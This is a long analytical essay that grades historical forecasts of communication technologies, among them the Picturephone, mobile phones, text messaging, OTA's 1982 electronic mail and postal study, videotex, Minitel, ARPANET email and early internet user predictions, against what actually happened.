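In a 1967 text reprinted in Click Americana's *See the revolutionary Picturephone*, AT&T said it was running studies to learn which uses people would consider most important, what picture quality those uses needed, and how often a typical customer would call. It also wanted to know what compromise a customer would make between features, performance and cost. These were sensible questions, but they all concerned people who had already decided to have a Picturephone.

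AT&T's past successes were also a misleading guide to the Picturephone's prospects. Until then, Bell Labs' inventions had always ended up in a successful product, according to NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone*, which draws on a 1992 analysis by former AT&T manager Michael Noll. A monopoly that improves a service people already need will have few commercial failures, and AT&T seems to have expected similar success with a service nobody needed yet.

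The forecast's clearest wrong assumption was about price. A billion dollars a year from a million sets is $1,000 per set, but in 1970 AT&T was charging $160 a month for 30 minutes of calls, or $1,920 a year. The forecast for 1980 therefore assumed that the price would roughly halve, which could happen only if the service grew. The picture took about 300 times as much bandwidth as the voice, and each set needed three pairs of wires instead of one. The image was black and white and about five inches square.

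The forecast also depended on wide adoption, because a Picturephone was not worth having until many other people had one. A subscriber in Pittsburgh in 1971 could see at most 32 others. The first ordinary telephones had the same problem, but they competed with a telegram or a walk across town, whereas the Picturephone competed with the telephone already on the desk.

Invention & Technology preferred a simpler explanation for the failed forecast, that most people don't want to see or be seen by the person they are calling, and described video calls over the internet as a niche product at best. Since cameras and bandwidth became cheap, video calls have become an everyday habit for a very large number of people, so reluctance to be seen can't have been the main obstacle, or at least not a permanent one.

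### Mobile phones in 2000

AT&T made the opposite mistake with mobile phones. According to American Heritage's *The Cell-Phone Revolution*, in 1980 it paid the consultants McKinsey & Company to forecast how many Americans would use them in 2000, and McKinsey predicted 900,000. The American regulator, the FCC, counted 109.5 million subscribers at the end of 2000, about 39 percent of the population and roughly 120 times the forecast.

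The source of the number is less certain than the number itself. People usually attribute it to McKinsey, but WINLAB's *McCaw/AT&T History* describes it as a projection that AT&T filed with the FCC, and Sisodia, a business professor who wrote about the industry in the 1990s, attributed it to Bell Labs. These accounts would be consistent if AT&T commissioned the number and then used it in its own filing, but the attribution to McKinsey is uncertain.

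Other forecasts were also too low, though later ones missed by less. Donald Porter, the marketing director of Telephone and Data Systems, made the 1984 forecast of two million. RCR Wireless News' *Robust carrier growth, consolidation has kept marketers busy* (2008) reports that it seemed boastful at the time.

| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Actual | Actual ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | McKinsey or AT&T | 0.9 million in 2000 | 109.5 million | 122 |
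| 1984 | Donald Porter | 2 million in 2000 | 109.5 million | 55 |
| 1984 | Fortune magazine | 1 million at the end of 1989 | 3.5 million | 3.5 |
| 1990 | Donaldson, Lufkin, Jenrette, an investment bank | 56–67 million in 2000 | 109.5 million | 1.6–2.0 |
| 1994 | Herschel Shosteck Associates, a consultancy | 60–90 million in 2004 | 182 million | 2.0–3.0 |

American Heritage picked most of these examples to make a point, so the table may leave out forecasters who were too optimistic. Still, if the forecasters had merely been uncertain, some of the five should have guessed too high.

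According to RCR Wireless News, commercial cellular service began in October 1983 and passed a million subscribers in less than four years. That was about thirteen years before the date given in the 1980 forecast.

One faulty input to the reasoning was the number of existing users. About 120,000 Americans had mobile phones in 1980, which made the market look small. That number was limited by how much radio spectrum the FCC had released, so it was a poor measure of how many people wanted a phone. The whole country had only 54 radiotelephone channels, and New York City's 12 channels served 700 customers. At least 25,000 people were on waiting lists, some for as long as ten years.

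Forecasters also assumed that the product would stay much as it was. *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market*, an article in the business newsletter So What?, which is not a strong source, says the consultants pointed to bulky handsets and poor batteries. Those observations were accurate. Even in 1983 a handset cost about $3,000 and was the size and weight of a brick, and service cost more than $100 a month. RCR Wireless News reports that many early forecasts simply assumed that 1 or 2 percent of the market would sign up, which would have seemed reasonable for phones that expensive and bulky.

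Motorola, which had built the first hand-held cellular phone, did no better. In 1980 it projected 207,399 phones in ten large American markets for 2000. Time's *In 1980, Motorola Had No Idea Where the Phone Market Would Be* lists what the company could not foresee, mainly how far mass production would cut prices and how much competition would follow the breakup of AT&T. Time's claim that the projection was about 400 times too low is unfair, because it compares a projection for ten markets with the number of phones in the whole country.

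AT&T's own engineers had a better idea of the market. Young (1979) wrote in *Advanced Mobile Phone Service*, an article in the Bell System's technical journal, that cellular design made large-scale mobile service "affordable to a sizable segment of the public". AT&T therefore had both of Pool's ingredients, but the people who supplied the demand figure either did not know what the engineers expected or did not believe it. FCC commissioner Robert E. Lee, who disapproved of mobile phones, also came closer than the consultants. In the late 1960s he worried that every family might someday believe its car had to have one, which he called "frivolously using spectrum".

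The same forecast led two companies to opposite decisions. AT&T gave up its cellular licences to the regional telephone companies in 1984 with little resistance. Craig McCaw, who owned a small cable television company, came across the 900,000 figure in 1981 and thought it was high enough to justify buying licences, though it later proved 120 times too low. Licences cost about $4.50 per inhabitant of the area they covered, and he used AT&T's data to persuade bankers that they were worth far more. By 1989 he was paying $350 per inhabitant to buy a rival. AT&T bought his company in a deal announced in 1993, for $11.5 billion or $12.6 billion, depending on the account.

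A single figure also hid how unsure the forecasters must have been. *What Next?* (Etheredge, 1997) retells an example Pool gave of this. If three outcomes had probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, Pool would predict the third, but would also predict, with a probability of 0.6, that he was wrong. AT&T would have learned more from a range and an estimate of the chance that prices would collapse.

Elton, in *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services*, went further and argued that nobody can predict with any confidence whether demand for a new kind of network will be sufficient. That seems right about the size of a market but too pessimistic about comparisons between products. Car phones had a waiting list even at a very high price, and the Picturephone never did. From this alone, an assessor in 1980 could have ranked the two products correctly, but could not have predicted 109 million mobile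 subscribers from a waiting list of 25,000 names.

### Text messaging

The engineers who designed GSM, the European standard for digital mobile phones, specified text messaging in the mid-1980s, long before anyone could use it. They expected little of it. According to a reader's notes on the blog WirelessMoves about Friedhelm Hillebrand's history, the engineers completely underestimated its reach.

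The industry misjudged who would use mobile phones. According to Finland Abroad's *The reluctant father of SMS*, it meant them for businessmen who were often on the road, and only for talking. When ordinary people began to buy them, some of the system's designers were upset that they used the phones for gossip and personal relationships. Telephone managers had made the same complaint about idle gossip in 1909.

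Price probably helped texting spread, since in much of Europe a text cost less than a call, which mattered more to teenagers than to salesmen with expense accounts. Texting also became popular in the United States. According to Light Reading's summary of the FCC's report on 2005, the volume of text messages was 48.7 billion, in a country with 213 million mobile subscribers.

Engineers designed and standardised text messaging and built it into every handset, yet planners still missed its main use, which was texting between friends. A 1985 list of mobile phone uses that left this out could have had perfect precision, but the omission would have lowered its recall. Hillebrand, who set the 160-character limit, told the Los Angeles Times (*Why text messages are limited to 160 characters*, 2009) that nobody had foreseen how quickly young people would take up texting, and he was still fascinated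 by stories of couples breaking up by text message.

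## Electronic mail and the volume of post

Very little of the reasoning behind the 1980 forecast of 900,000 mobile phones survives. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) report *Implications of Electronic Mail and Message Systems for the U.S. Postal Service* (1982) gives nearly all the assumptions behind its forecast, so anyone can redo the arithmetic and see which part failed. The report answered congressional committees that had asked how much mail the US Postal Service (USPS) would lose to computers, and how the loss would affect postage rates, deliveries and jobs. Ithiel de Sola Pool sat on its advisory panel.

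A commission set up by Congress had already estimated in 1977 that electronic messages and payments could replace about a quarter of first-class letters by 1985, according to The Postal Record (2023), the magazine of the letter carriers' union. Other studies from that year predicted that total mail would decline by the early 1980s. OTA acknowledged that none of this had happened yet, but thought a decline was now more realistic because many companies had started to sell electronic messaging and people were buying home computers.

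### How the model worked

OTA started with a survey of the 93 billion pieces of mail that Americans sent in 1977, and sorted them by content, sender and recipient. Letters and cards between households made up only about 7 percent. Businesses and other organisations sent more than four-fifths of the total, mostly bills, statements, advertising and correspondence.

OTA then considered three electronic rivals. Electronic payments would remove bills and cheques from the mail. Printed electronic mail would travel by wire to a post office near the recipient, where staff would print it for a letter carrier to deliver, so the Postal Service would keep that part of the business. All-electronic mail would go from screen to screen, as it already did among researchers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. For each kind of mail, OTA judged what share could ever move to each rival. For electronic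 payments, it set the ceiling at 90 percent of bills, 100 percent of cheques and no merchandise. Electronic payments could take 28 percent of all mail, and electronic messages another 39 percent. The study's best-known statement, that two-thirds or more of the mail could be handled electronically, comes from these figures.

The speed of the change came from a substitution curve, with f as the share of the available mail that has gone over by year t and k as the speed. Instead of the year in which the share reaches one half, OTA estimated the year in which it would reach 5 percent. If t₅ is that year, the same curve becomes

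f = 1 / (1 + 19 × exp(−k(t − t₅)))

because at 5 percent there are 19 unconverted letters for every converted one. With k = 0.2, the share takes 20 years to climb from 5 to about 75 percent.

Household bills illustrate the method. Businesses sent households 8.9 billion bills in 1977. OTA projected 15.4 billion for 2000 by assuming 2 percent annual growth and adding 10 percent because mail had grown faster than it had assumed between 1977 and 1981. OTA expected electronic payments to reach 5 percent in 1985, with k = 0.2, which gives f = 0.51 in 2000. Multiplying f by the 90 percent ceiling and the number of bills gives 7.1 billion bills replaced by electronic payments. By the same formula, with other dates and speeds, 2.3 billion of the remaining bills would be printed in people's homes and 5.1 billion at the post office. That leaves 0.9 billion ordinary paper bills, or about 6 percent.

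The growth rate of mail volume was OTA's other main input. Volume had grown an average of 2 percent a year since 1900, about 1 percent a year between 1971 and 1976, and more than 3 percent in three of the four years before the study. OTA used 2 percent for its main run and tried 1 and 3 percent as alternatives.

### What OTA concluded, and what happened

OTA concluded that mail volume would probably peak within ten years and fall below the 1981 level of 110 billion pieces in the 1990s. It projected 70 to 110 billion pieces in 2000 "under any plausible scenario". The table compares two of its runs, which include printed electronic mail, with the volumes USPS later recorded, in billions of pieces.

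| Year | OTA, 2% growth | OTA, 3% growth | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 116 | 125 | 140 |
| 1990 | 118 | 134 | 166 |
| 1995 | 106 | 127 | 181 |
| 2000 | 89 | 111 | 208 |

The forecast was wrong by 1985, three years after publication. Total mail volume did not peak until 2006, at 213 billion pieces, and first fell below its 1981 level in 2025, at 109 billion.

The published range of 70 to 110 billion pieces reflects doubt about the growth of mail and almost none about how much of it electronics would replace. The two ends of the range match the runs with 1 and 3 percent annual growth, and in both, as in the main run, the Postal Service loses about 45 percent of its mail to electronics. The range could be misread as an allowance for doubt about how fast electronic mail would spread. If mail had grown by 2 percent a year for 19 years, the starting volume of 110 billion pieces would have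 become about 160 billion, and the range would imply that electronics had taken anywhere from 31 to 56 percent.

Actual mail volume grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2000, net of any losses to electronics. OTA's main forecast for 2000 was about 120 billion pieces too low. If electronics had replaced no mail by then, 72 billion of that error would come from predicted replacement that did not happen and 48 billion from mail growing faster than 2 percent a year. Most of the error in the early years came from growth, because OTA expected electronics to have replaced very little mail by 1985.

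Faster growth alone can't explain the forecast's error. For 208 billion pieces to remain after a 45 percent loss, mail would have had to grow by nearly 7 percent a year, not counting the loss, and OTA considered even 4 percent unlikely over the long term.

To test its assumptions, OTA ran the model nine ways, changing one input at a time, and got between 63 and 111 billion pieces for 2000. Combining the three changes most favourable to paper (3 percent growth, electronic payments spreading at half the speed, and all-electronic mail arriving three years late) gives roughly 140 billion. The actual volume was outside the range the model could produce with inputs that OTA found reasonable, which suggests that the fault was in the model's structure.

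### Why the mail kept growing

OTA's model allowed for computers replacing ordinary letters, but none of its nine runs had computers increasing the number of ordinary letters. OTA did expect electronic services to generate new messages, and one run doubled the traffic in printed electronic mail for this reason.

Computers probably increased the volume of post. A company with its customers on a computer can print a separate bill or offer for each of them at little cost, and the customer needs only a letterbox to receive it. Banks and insurance companies were already preparing their mailings this way before 1982. All-electronic mail required both sender and recipient to have equipment. OTA pointed out that if half of households had a terminal, only a quarter of pairs of households could write to each other, so it projected a slower shift to electronic mail for personal letters.

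The mix of mail fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. First-class mail, the class for letters, bills and payments, rose from 61 billion pieces in 1981 to 104 billion in 2000, according to USPS (2026). All other mail, most of it advertising, grew faster, from 49 billion to 104 billion. The study itself had already reported that third-class mail, mainly bulk advertising, grew by 52 percent in ten years, but OTA applied the same growth rate to every kind of mail. The economy also did better than OTA assumed in 1982, a recession year, and no available figure separates that effect from the effect of cheap computer printing.

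### Direction, uses and timing

FedTech (2013), a magazine for government technology managers, judged that "the prediction was accurate, but the timeline wasn't." That is generous, but OTA was right about the direction. Mail volume peaked and then fell because people moved their messages and payments to computers. First-class mail, which OTA correctly identified as the most exposed, peaked in 2001 and was down to 42 billion pieces in 2025.

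Most of the uses OTA listed came about, including paying bills, receiving statements, writing to colleagues and looking at advertising on screens. But OTA built its list from the contents of the mail, so it left out messages that nobody would have mailed. Studies of the telephone's future that treated it as a faster telegraph had the same gap. The share of actual uses that OTA anticipated is therefore lower than the share of its listed uses that came about, though nobody has counted by how much.

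The forecast decline came much too early. Mullins's rule for grading old forecasts allows an error of 30 percent of the forecast horizon, so the forecast would have counted as correct if the peak had come as late as 1995, but the actual peak came in 2006. OTA's main model run put first-class mail, including printed electronic mail, at 45 billion pieces in 2000. Actual volume did not fall to that level until 2024.

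OTA warned its readers about most of this. It wrote that it did not mean the study as a prediction and asked them to look at general trends instead of specific numbers. It said that the models were very sensitive to their starting assumptions and assumed a future without surprises, and it admitted that its estimates of how far electronics could go were on the high side. These are good caveats, but they are hard to reconcile with a range that OTA said would hold under any plausible scenario, or with its advice that Congress start planning at once because most of the opportunities would be gone by the time the losses showed. A legislator who took that advice literally would have prepared the Postal Service for a shrinking business at the start of its fastest expansion in decades.

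### Postal jobs

OTA expected the Postal Service to need 20 to 25 percent fewer staff in 2000 than the 667,000 it had in 1980, or 500,000 to 534,000 people. Instead, it had 787,538 career employees in 2000 (USPS, *Number of Postal Employees Since 1926*, 2026). The total including temporary staff was 891,005 in 2001 (Kosar, *U.S. Postal Service Workforce Size and Employment Categories, 1986-2006*, 2007).

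This was a forecast of a consequence, and it depended on the forecast of use. OTA assumed that 61 percent of postal labour varied with the volume of mail and 39 percent did not, and that productivity would rise by 1.5 percent a year. Its published results fit this equation, where V is the volume of mail and p the productivity index:

staff in 2000 / staff in 1980 = 0.61 × (V₂₀₀₀ / V₁₉₈₀) / p + 0.39

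With p = 1.35 and OTA's forecast of 88.5 billion pieces, down from 106.3 billion in 1980, the ratio of staff to the 1980 level is 0.77, or 23 percent fewer. With the actual volume of 208 billion pieces, the ratio is 1.28, or about 850,000 people, which falls between the count of career employees and the count that includes temporary workers. OTA therefore understood the link between mail and jobs quite well, and its error came entirely from its volume forecast.

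OTA also ranked the effects on postal jobs correctly. It expected clerks and mail handlers to lose the most, city letter carriers less and rural carriers least. Kosar's figures for 1986 to 2001 show clerks and handlers down by 2 percent, city carriers up by 7 percent and full-time rural carriers up by 66 percent.

Congress already had a similar warning from its auditor, then called the General Accounting Office. GAO's *Implications of Electronic Mail for the Postal Service's Work Force* (1981) projected that the workforce would shrink by about 200,000 work-years by 2000, from 673,000 in 1979. GAO averaged the results of four consultants' studies and ran the average through the Postal Service's own forecasting model, without testing which assumptions most affected the outcome. The Postmaster General called the results "guesstimates". Even GAO's lowest estimate, which assumed no growth in electronic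 communication, was a loss of 88,000 work-years, because GAO also assumed, wrongly, that productivity would rise by 3 percent a year.

The GAO and OTA findings were not independent, so their agreement was weaker confirmation than it seemed. One of the four studies that GAO averaged, done at George Washington University in 1977, used the same kind of substitution curve as OTA. Its lead author, Fred Wood, later directed the OTA study.

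OTA calculated that a first-class letter brought in 20 cents and cost 13 cents to handle, so losing 10 billion letters would remove $700 million that had been paying for post offices and delivery rounds. The financial damage did come, but much later. *USPS warns of major changes to post offices and mail delivery* (Sanders, 2026) reports that the Postal Service lost $6.5 billion in the latest fiscal year and warned of drastic cuts. The Postmaster General also blames the cost of retirement plans, so the decline of letters is not the only cause.

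### E-COM

OTA could observe a live experiment, E-COM, which the Postal Service launched in January 1982. Businesses sent messages from their computers, in batches of at least 200, to any of 25 post offices. Staff there printed the messages, put them in envelopes and had them delivered within two days. The first page cost 26 cents, when a stamp cost 20 cents.

RCA, the electronics company that had advised the Postal Service, had estimated that printed electronic mail could reach 25 billion pieces a year. OTA thought this too high and recommended planning for 7 to 17 billion in about 20 years. Its main projection was that all services of this kind would carry 2.5 billion pieces in 1985. E-COM carried 3.2 million messages in its first year and 23 million in fiscal 1984, and closed in September 1985, according to USPS's *E-COM, Electronic Computer Originated Mail*. Customers sent 40 million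 messages in 1980 through Mailgram, a similar service run with Western Union. Even with these added, E-COM's total for 1984, its best year, comes to about a fortieth of OTA's main projection for 1985. OTA's slow-growth projection for 1985, 40 million, was close, but it then rose to 600 million within another five years or so.

Ellis (2013), in *The Premature Death of Electronic Mail*, blames politics for E-COM's failure. Telecommunications companies fought E-COM before two regulators and in effect forced a more expensive redesign. The Postal Rate Commission, which reviewed postage, later recommended 52 cents for the first page, and the Postal Service's governors rejected that rate because it would have priced the service out of the market. This convincingly explains why E-COM cost so much, but it can't explain the error in OTA's total. The model counted printed electronic mail as post, so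 a successful E-COM would only have kept the volume up.

E-COM was also based on the correct observation that businesses had computers and households had letterboxes. The Postal Service expected to print the letters, but businesses could print and post their own for less, so they used ordinary mail.

### Working from home

Forecasts that telecommunications would replace commuting assumed that messages would substitute for trips, just as they were expected to substitute for letters. Jack Nilles, an engineer at the University of Southern California, coined the word "telecommuting" in 1973. He and his colleagues studied an insurance company in Los Angeles and proposed that its clerks work in small offices near their homes. The writer Alvin Toffler went further in *The Third Wave* (1980), arguing that if as few as 10 to 20 percent of workers moved their jobs home over the next 20 to 30 years,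 the economy, cities, families and politics would change almost beyond recognition.

According to the US Census Bureau, 2.3 percent of workers mainly worked at home in 1980, many of them farmers. The share rose to 3.3 percent in 2000 and 4.3 percent in 2010, so Toffler's condition was not met within his time horizon. The number of people travelling to work rose by about 30 million between 1980 and 2000 as the workforce grew, much as mail volume grew despite some replacement by electronic mail.

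The share of people working at home rose from 5.7 percent in 2019 to 17.9 percent in 2021, when the pandemic closed offices, and was still about 14 percent in 2023. The technology had been good enough for many office jobs for years, but employers' habits had mostly held people back. A substitution curve fitted to the figures up to 2019 would have put 14 percent decades away. The share has now passed Toffler's threshold, about ten years late. City centres have lost office workers and some families have moved, but the economy and politics remain quite recognisable, so Toffler's forecast of the consequences was less accurate than his forecast of the number of people working at home.

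## Home information services and the internet

While forecasters of the post began with letters that people were already sending, other forecasters began with a new line into the home and listed what people might want from it. Paul Baran made the most admired of these lists in 1970 at the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California that he had helped to found. In the early 1960s, at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, he had come up with packet switching, which breaks a message into small blocks that travel separately and is still how the internet works.

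### Baran's thirty services

Baran and his colleague Andrew Lipinski ran a Delphi survey on services that a two-way, high-capacity line could bring into the home. Each expert had to answer questions about every service, so Baran and Lipinski limited the list to thirty they thought sensible. Roger W. Hough and Associates' *Pilot Study to Develop a Methodology to Forecast Canadian Demand* (1979), a consultants' report for the Canadian government, reprints the list. The consultants put the survey's cost at about $250,000 and named AT&T as the sponsor, while the Institute for the Future's *Forecasting the Internet*, a tribute to Baran, credits a grant from ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency.

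In *Broad-Band Interactive Communication Services to the Home* (1975), Baran expected the market for these services to start in 1980 and grow to $20 billion a year. If all of the roughly 63 million households in the United States in 1970 had subscribed, that would be about $26 a month from each, or roughly a sixth of what AT&T charged for a Picturephone. Baran recognised that total revenue would be large but revenue per household would be small.

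Much of the list resembles what people now do on the internet. Baran's households would look through shop catalogues on a screen, order groceries, move money, book flights, check the weather, choose a film from a library and read a newspaper arranged to suit them. They could also see a Japanese restaurant's menu and reserve a table. One reader of Boing Boing's *Prophecies of the Internet, 1971* (2011) scored the list at 30 out of 30, and another objected only to the remote secretary who types dictated letters.

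A stricter grading would also consider how each service was supposed to work. Baran expected letters to travel between home fax machines, advertisers to send large colour pages, evening classes to be taught on live television, and the daily paper to come off a printer overnight. Marking those four wrong, along with the secretary, leaves 25 of 30 correct, a precision of 83 percent. Baran also listed a computer that takes part in a meeting by answering factual questions and working out trends. That would have counted as a failure until a few years ago, but AI assistants can now do it.

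Baran's date was much worse. Under Mullins's 30 percent rule, a 1970 forecast for 1980 had to come true by 1983. Hardly any of the market existed by then, so the forecasts for most of the thirty services would have failed the test.

If the ten main uses of the internet at home are messages, social media, video, looking things up, news, shopping, banking, games, music and paid work, the recall of Baran's list is 60 or 70 percent. The list covers messages, video, news, shopping, banking and work, and recall is 70 percent if its "library access" counts as looking things up, which it partly covers. Games, music and social media are missing. Splitting shopping into groceries, clothes and books would raise the figure. Weighting the uses by time would probably lower it, because people spend many hours on social media and games.

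A commenter at Boing Boing pointed out the largest gap in Baran's list of services: the user is always a consumer of information. This is slightly unfair, because Baran included household mail and work from home, but none of his services involves people writing, filming or singing for strangers.

Games were the first important omission from the lists of predicted uses. The British Post Office opened Prestel, a videotex service, in 1979. Videotex sent pages of text and simple graphics over a telephone line to a television set or terminal, and let the user reply. At a seminar that May, people involved in Prestel reported that games were earning the most money, with encyclopedia-style information far behind. Roger W. Hough and Associates partly blamed the problems with such lists on the Delphi method, which surveys experts. Technical experts know whether a service can work, but they rarely have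 any special knowledge of what other people will buy.

The consultants also doubted that anyone could forecast demand for a whole category of services. Pay television and home security had each grown quickly while the other services in their categories lagged. In 1970 one of the consultants had helped draw up a list of about 400 possible services. By 1979 a great many of the business services on the list existed, but almost none of the home services did. The list had also omitted pay television and videotex.

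In the second part of *Broad-Band Interactive Communication Services to the Home* (1975), Baran reported little progress in four years and suggested that the government might have to help develop standards. He thought the services could still arrive in the late 1970s or mid-1980s. By 1982 he was developing a cable system of his own and described the obstacle to home services as a "chicken and egg" problem. Households would not buy the equipment until there were services to use, and companies would not create services until enough households had the equipment.

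*PacketCable*, Baran's 1982 account of the PacketCable system, listed electronic mail and electronic games among the services the system would support. The keyboard that subscribers needed to write mail was an optional extra.

### Forty percent of households

The Institute for the Future produced another assessment in 1982, *Teletext and Videotex in the United States*, for the National Science Foundation. Teletext sent pages to the home but, unlike videotex, took no replies. According to the New York Times story *Technology Could Transform Society* (Reinhold, 1982), the institute estimated that 40 percent of American households would have videotex by the end of the century.

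The US government's household survey of August 2000 found that 41.5 percent of households had internet access. Almost none of them had videotex as the institute described it. Pew Research Center's *32 years ago, experts foresaw much of today's digital world* attributes the failure of videotex and teletext mainly to slow speeds and the lack of common standards.

Under the narrow definition of "videotex", the forecast failed completely. But Walton (1982) reports in the Education Week story *Video Merger of Home and School Is Envisioned* that the institute's researchers also used the word for any system that provides electronic information to the home. The internet fits that broader definition, under which the 18-year forecast was off by less than two percentage points.

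Luck seems to have had a part in this, judging by the institute's other forecasts. Walton reports a best estimate that close to 40 percent of households could be using teletext by the early 1990s, which did not happen. The researchers also expected two-way cable to grow from 60,000 homes in 1981 to 10 million by 1990, according to Library Systems Newsletter's *Two-way cable growth forecast* (1982). They thought the speed of adoption would depend mainly on the number of advertisers, since advertising would lower the price to subscribers. Advertising came to pay for many websites, but most households that went online in the 1990s bought a computer and paid a monthly fee for access.

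The social forecasts assumed widespread use, which the internet had more or less achieved by 2000. In the institute's forecast for 1998, families would work, study and shop at home, and old people might move back in with their children because they could earn money at a terminal. People would choose their friends by interest instead of by age or class. Customers would order directly from factories, which would make goods only to order. New professions would develop around managing information, and companies would learn a good deal about what people did at home.

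Pew Research Center picked seven projections that sounded familiar in 2014, including on-demand music, news tailored to the reader and working hours that no longer fit an eight-to-five day. It also picked three that had not happened or were not yet common: regular electronic referenda, computers that order groceries automatically, and a politics with hundreds of slates of candidates instead of two parties. Pew chose these ten for an article about how much the forecasters had got right, so the seven-in-ten success rate may not represent the forecasts as a whole.

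Even the forecasts that look clearly wrong are hard to score. The researchers wrote that videotex "might" mean the end of the two-party system, which is not a forecast under Mullins's lexicon. In *The Binding Uncertainty of the Present*, published on The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly scored the social forecasts as "KINDA". Most of them had come true for some people, but the institute never said how many people that had to be for a forecast to count as correct.

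Kelly's better criticism was about the word "two-way". In 1982 it meant that a large company sent material to customers, who could reply to the company. Kelly thought the main development of the 1990s was that users communicated with one another, many to many. A forecast of 40 percent of households could be right about the number and still be wrong about whom those households would communicate with.

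### What videotex subscribers did

The first commercial services closely matched what the institute had described. Knight-Ridder, an American newspaper publisher, opened a videotex service called Viewtron in southern Florida in 1983. Subscribers could read the news, shop and bank from a terminal. It closed in 1986 after losing about $50 million. *The Market for New Residential Services* reports that companies' forecasts from the early 1980s ranged from 4 million to 25 million American videotex households in 1990, and that about one million subscribed in December 1990.

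Canada was developing its own system, Telidon, and consultants had calculated that there could be 600,000 terminals by 1986. Roger W. Hough and Associates compared this figure with the early growth of older inventions and judged it too optimistic. Starting from an assumed 3,000 terminals in 1980, Telidon would have had to grow by about 142 percent a year for six years. American telephones had grown by 80 percent a year in their first five years and cars by 60 percent, although television and computers had grown by about 300 percent.

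This kind of check can only catch forecasts that are too high. As Elton pointed out, every product in the comparison had succeeded, so the method gives an upper limit on demand but doesn't show whether there will be any.

France solved the chicken-and-egg problem of terminals and services by paying for the terminals. From the early 1980s its telephone administration lent subscribers a small terminal, the Minitel, free of charge. It expected to recover the cost by printing fewer telephone directories and charging for time spent on other services. By 1990 the French had more than five million terminals. At the same rate per head, the United States would have had about 22 million, close to the top of the range that American forecasters had given. Perhaps the forecasters' main error was to assume that Americans would pay for the terminals themselves. But a free terminal is weaker evidence of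 demand than a purchased one, and some of the French terminals probably went unused.

The French used the Minitel to look up telephone numbers, check train times and bank accounts, and order from catalogues, as its planners had intended, but they also found an unintended use for it, chatting with strangers. By the usual account this began in Strasbourg, on a local trial service called Gretel. Its staff could send messages to users who needed help, and some users worked out how to write to one another the same way. Companies then opened chat services across the country, many of them erotic, and these became some of the most profitable services on the network.

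Elton concluded from cases like this that planners often misjudge where the content of a new communication service will come from. It comes either from the service's users, as with the telephone, or from companies that produce it for them, as with television. Planners thought of the early telephone as a way to relay concerts, of television as a way for one person to see another, and of videotex as a way to deliver pages that publishers had written.

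### Mail on the ARPANET

ARPA paid for the ARPANET, which began running in 1969, so that researchers at one university could use the computers at another. Lawrence Roberts, who planned the network, considered messages between users but wrote in 1967 that they were not an important reason to build a network of scientific computers. A list of uses based on his paper would have included electronic mail, but near the bottom.

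People at MIT had been leaving messages for other users of the same computer since about 1965. In 1971 Ray Tomlinson, an engineer at the company that had built the ARPANET's switching equipment, combined a program for such messages with one that copied files between machines, so that people could send messages to mailboxes on other computers. In 1972 Roberts wrote a program to list, file and answer the messages. A 1973 study for ARPA found that mail made up about three-quarters of the ARPANET's traffic.

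Sharing computers was harder than it sounded because each machine had its own commands, which users from other sites had to learn. Sending email took a minute to learn, and the people building the network were in different cities and had a lot to discuss.

Two other people close to the project better anticipated how the network would be used. J. C. R. Licklider had run ARPA's computing office a few years earlier, and Robert Taylor ran it while Roberts was planning the network. In a 1968 article they argued that people would soon communicate better through a computer than face to face, and would form communities around shared interests instead of shared places. They had already seen small communities form around the few computers that many people could use at once.

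The 1967 paper and the 1968 article probably differ because Roberts was thinking about what the machines could do for one another, while Licklider and Taylor were thinking about what the people around them were doing. Roger W. Hough and Associates also recommended studying users, in their case for business services. Their "leading edge" method was to study in depth how the most advanced users already employed a technology and scale up from there. It would have worked well for electronic mail. But the method depends on finding users who resemble the later ones, and the messages engineers sent one another did not show how many people would want to look at strangers' holiday photographs.

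### Predictions about the internet, 1993 to 1995

By 1993, forecasters could watch people using the internet. Book and Frontani, in *Forecasting the Internet*, collected 244 statements that writers made from 1993 to 1995 about where it would lead, following the method that Pool had used on 186 predictions about the telephone. They searched a newspaper database and drew mainly on The New York Times, Wired magazine and *Being Digital*, a 1995 book by the MIT professor Nicholas Negroponte. For each statement they recorded who made it, its subject, and whether it was about how people would use the internet, how it would change society, or both.

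They sorted the statements into nine themes: society, the economy, content, security and privacy, infrastructure, hardware and software, a smaller world, schools, and the professions. The internet predictions were more likely than the telephone predictions to describe a use without a social consequence. Most of the forecasters had a stake in the internet, although not all were engineers. The choice of publications favoured prominent enthusiasts.

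Book and Frontani did not grade the statements, because most were too vague to test. They cite Negroponte's forecast that people would program software agents to find articles and assemble a personal newspaper. Some people had done so by the time of the study, but Negroponte had not said how many would. Baran had put almost the same newspaper second on his list in 1970.

Online chat takes up one page of the catalogue at the back of the study, compared with four for electronic commerce and five for infrastructure. CompuServe, an American online service, had run chat channels since 1980, and the Minitel's were notorious, so the forecasters seem to have paid little attention to something people already did. Some writers did predict, in more general terms, that people would gather online. Esther Dyson, who wrote about the computer industry, compared the internet to a shopping mall with cafes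 where people would meet, and another contributor to Wired looked forward to scattered individuals forming groups. A generous grader could count these as forecasts of social media.

Tim Berners-Lee, who designed the web in 1990 for physicists to share documents, had reservations about its popular use, much as telephone managers had about gossip. He worried that images would clog the network and that people would use a serious medium for recreation. Marc Andreessen, then a student at the University of Illinois, thought that ordinary people would come only for the pictures, and helped write a browser that displayed them. Andreessen was right about what would attract people, but much of what they later did online depended on Berners-Lee's insistence that publishing on the web should be as easy as reading it.

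Predictions of how many people would use the internet were easier to grade. The table compares them with the earlier forecasts for videotex.

| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1980s | Several companies | 4–25 million US videotex households in 1990 | About 1 million |
| 1982 | Institute for the Future | 40% of US households with two-way videotex by 2000 | 41.5% had internet access |
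| 1992 | Vinton Cerf | 100 million US internet users by the end of the decade | 116.5 million in August 2000 |
| 1994 | Vinton Cerf | 300 million users worldwide by the end of the decade | Roughly 360–410 million at the end of 2000 |
| 1993–1995 | Nicholas Negroponte | 1 billion users by 2000 | Reached in about 2005 |

Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, came close both times. The number of computers connected to the internet had risen from 10,000 in 1987 to 100,000 in 1989, and he only had to judge how long such fast growth would last. The videotex forecasters had no such trend to extend, because there were hardly any subscribers yet.

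### Services that need other users

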